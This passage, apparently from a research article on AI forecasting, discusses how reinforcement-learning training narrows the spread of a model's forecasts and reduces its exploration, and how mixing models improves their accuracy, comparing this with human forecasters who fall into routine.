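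This applies to bots that match professional forecasters, and to Mantic's trained model, which scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The best mixture gave the trained model 40% of the weight and outperformed every model on its own. Mantic appears to have chosen the mixture using the test questions, which would exaggerate the benefit. But mixing equally accurate models that disagree always gives some benefit, so neither model had used all the available information.

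Nearly identical probabilities from forecasters with very different methods would be better evidence of a limit. The closest example is the three-way tie that Singh found, and even there the market did slightly better, apparently because it had live information. Such a limit holds only for the information available at the time. More practice with the same information can't get a forecaster past it, but practice at searching for new information might.

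### When the forecaster stops exploring

Reinforcement learning can also stop working when a model's answers to a question become too similar. If every answer is 50%, they all earn the same reward, so training on that question provides no signal for changing the model's forecasts. This may have kept Levy's outcome-trained models at 50%.

Partial narrowing can also do harm. Suppose a useful line of reasoning, such as checking a party's rules for replacing its leader, appears in one attempt out of 100. With eight attempts per question, it will appear at least once on about 8% of the questions where it would help, and training can then reward it. If it becomes ten times rarer, that share falls to 0.8%, and the model may never learn to use it.

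Turtel and colleagues' results suggest that training somewhat narrows the range of a model's forecasts. Before training, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.007 over using them individually. After training, it improved the score by only 0.003 to 0.004, depending on the reward. Combining forecasts helps only if they differ, so the trained models' forecasts were probably closer together, typically five or six percentage points from their average instead of about nine. Less random scatter is good, but it's unclear from the scores whether training also removed some useful ideas.

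A model's probabilities can also move towards 0% and 100% when training divides rewards by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues tested versions of their model saved at different points in training and found that, with the division, probability scores got worse the more the model trained.

Developers can encourage variety in a model's output, but this can conflict with accuracy. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a small bonus for variety and a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. Turtel and colleagues left out the penalty because keeping the model close to its starting point would have reduced forecast quality.

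People may stop exploring when forecasting becomes routine. Someone who always reads the same sources and starts from the same kind of base rate learns only how well that approach works. In the Good Judgment Project's second year, trained veterans did better than untrained ones with the same pool of questions, so the events themselves weren't limiting the untrained group. Routine may have held them back, but they may also have seen too few outcomes to work out what the training taught. Researchers could investigate by recruiting forecasters whose scores have been flat for years and asking a random half to try unfamiliar methods, without telling them which ones work.
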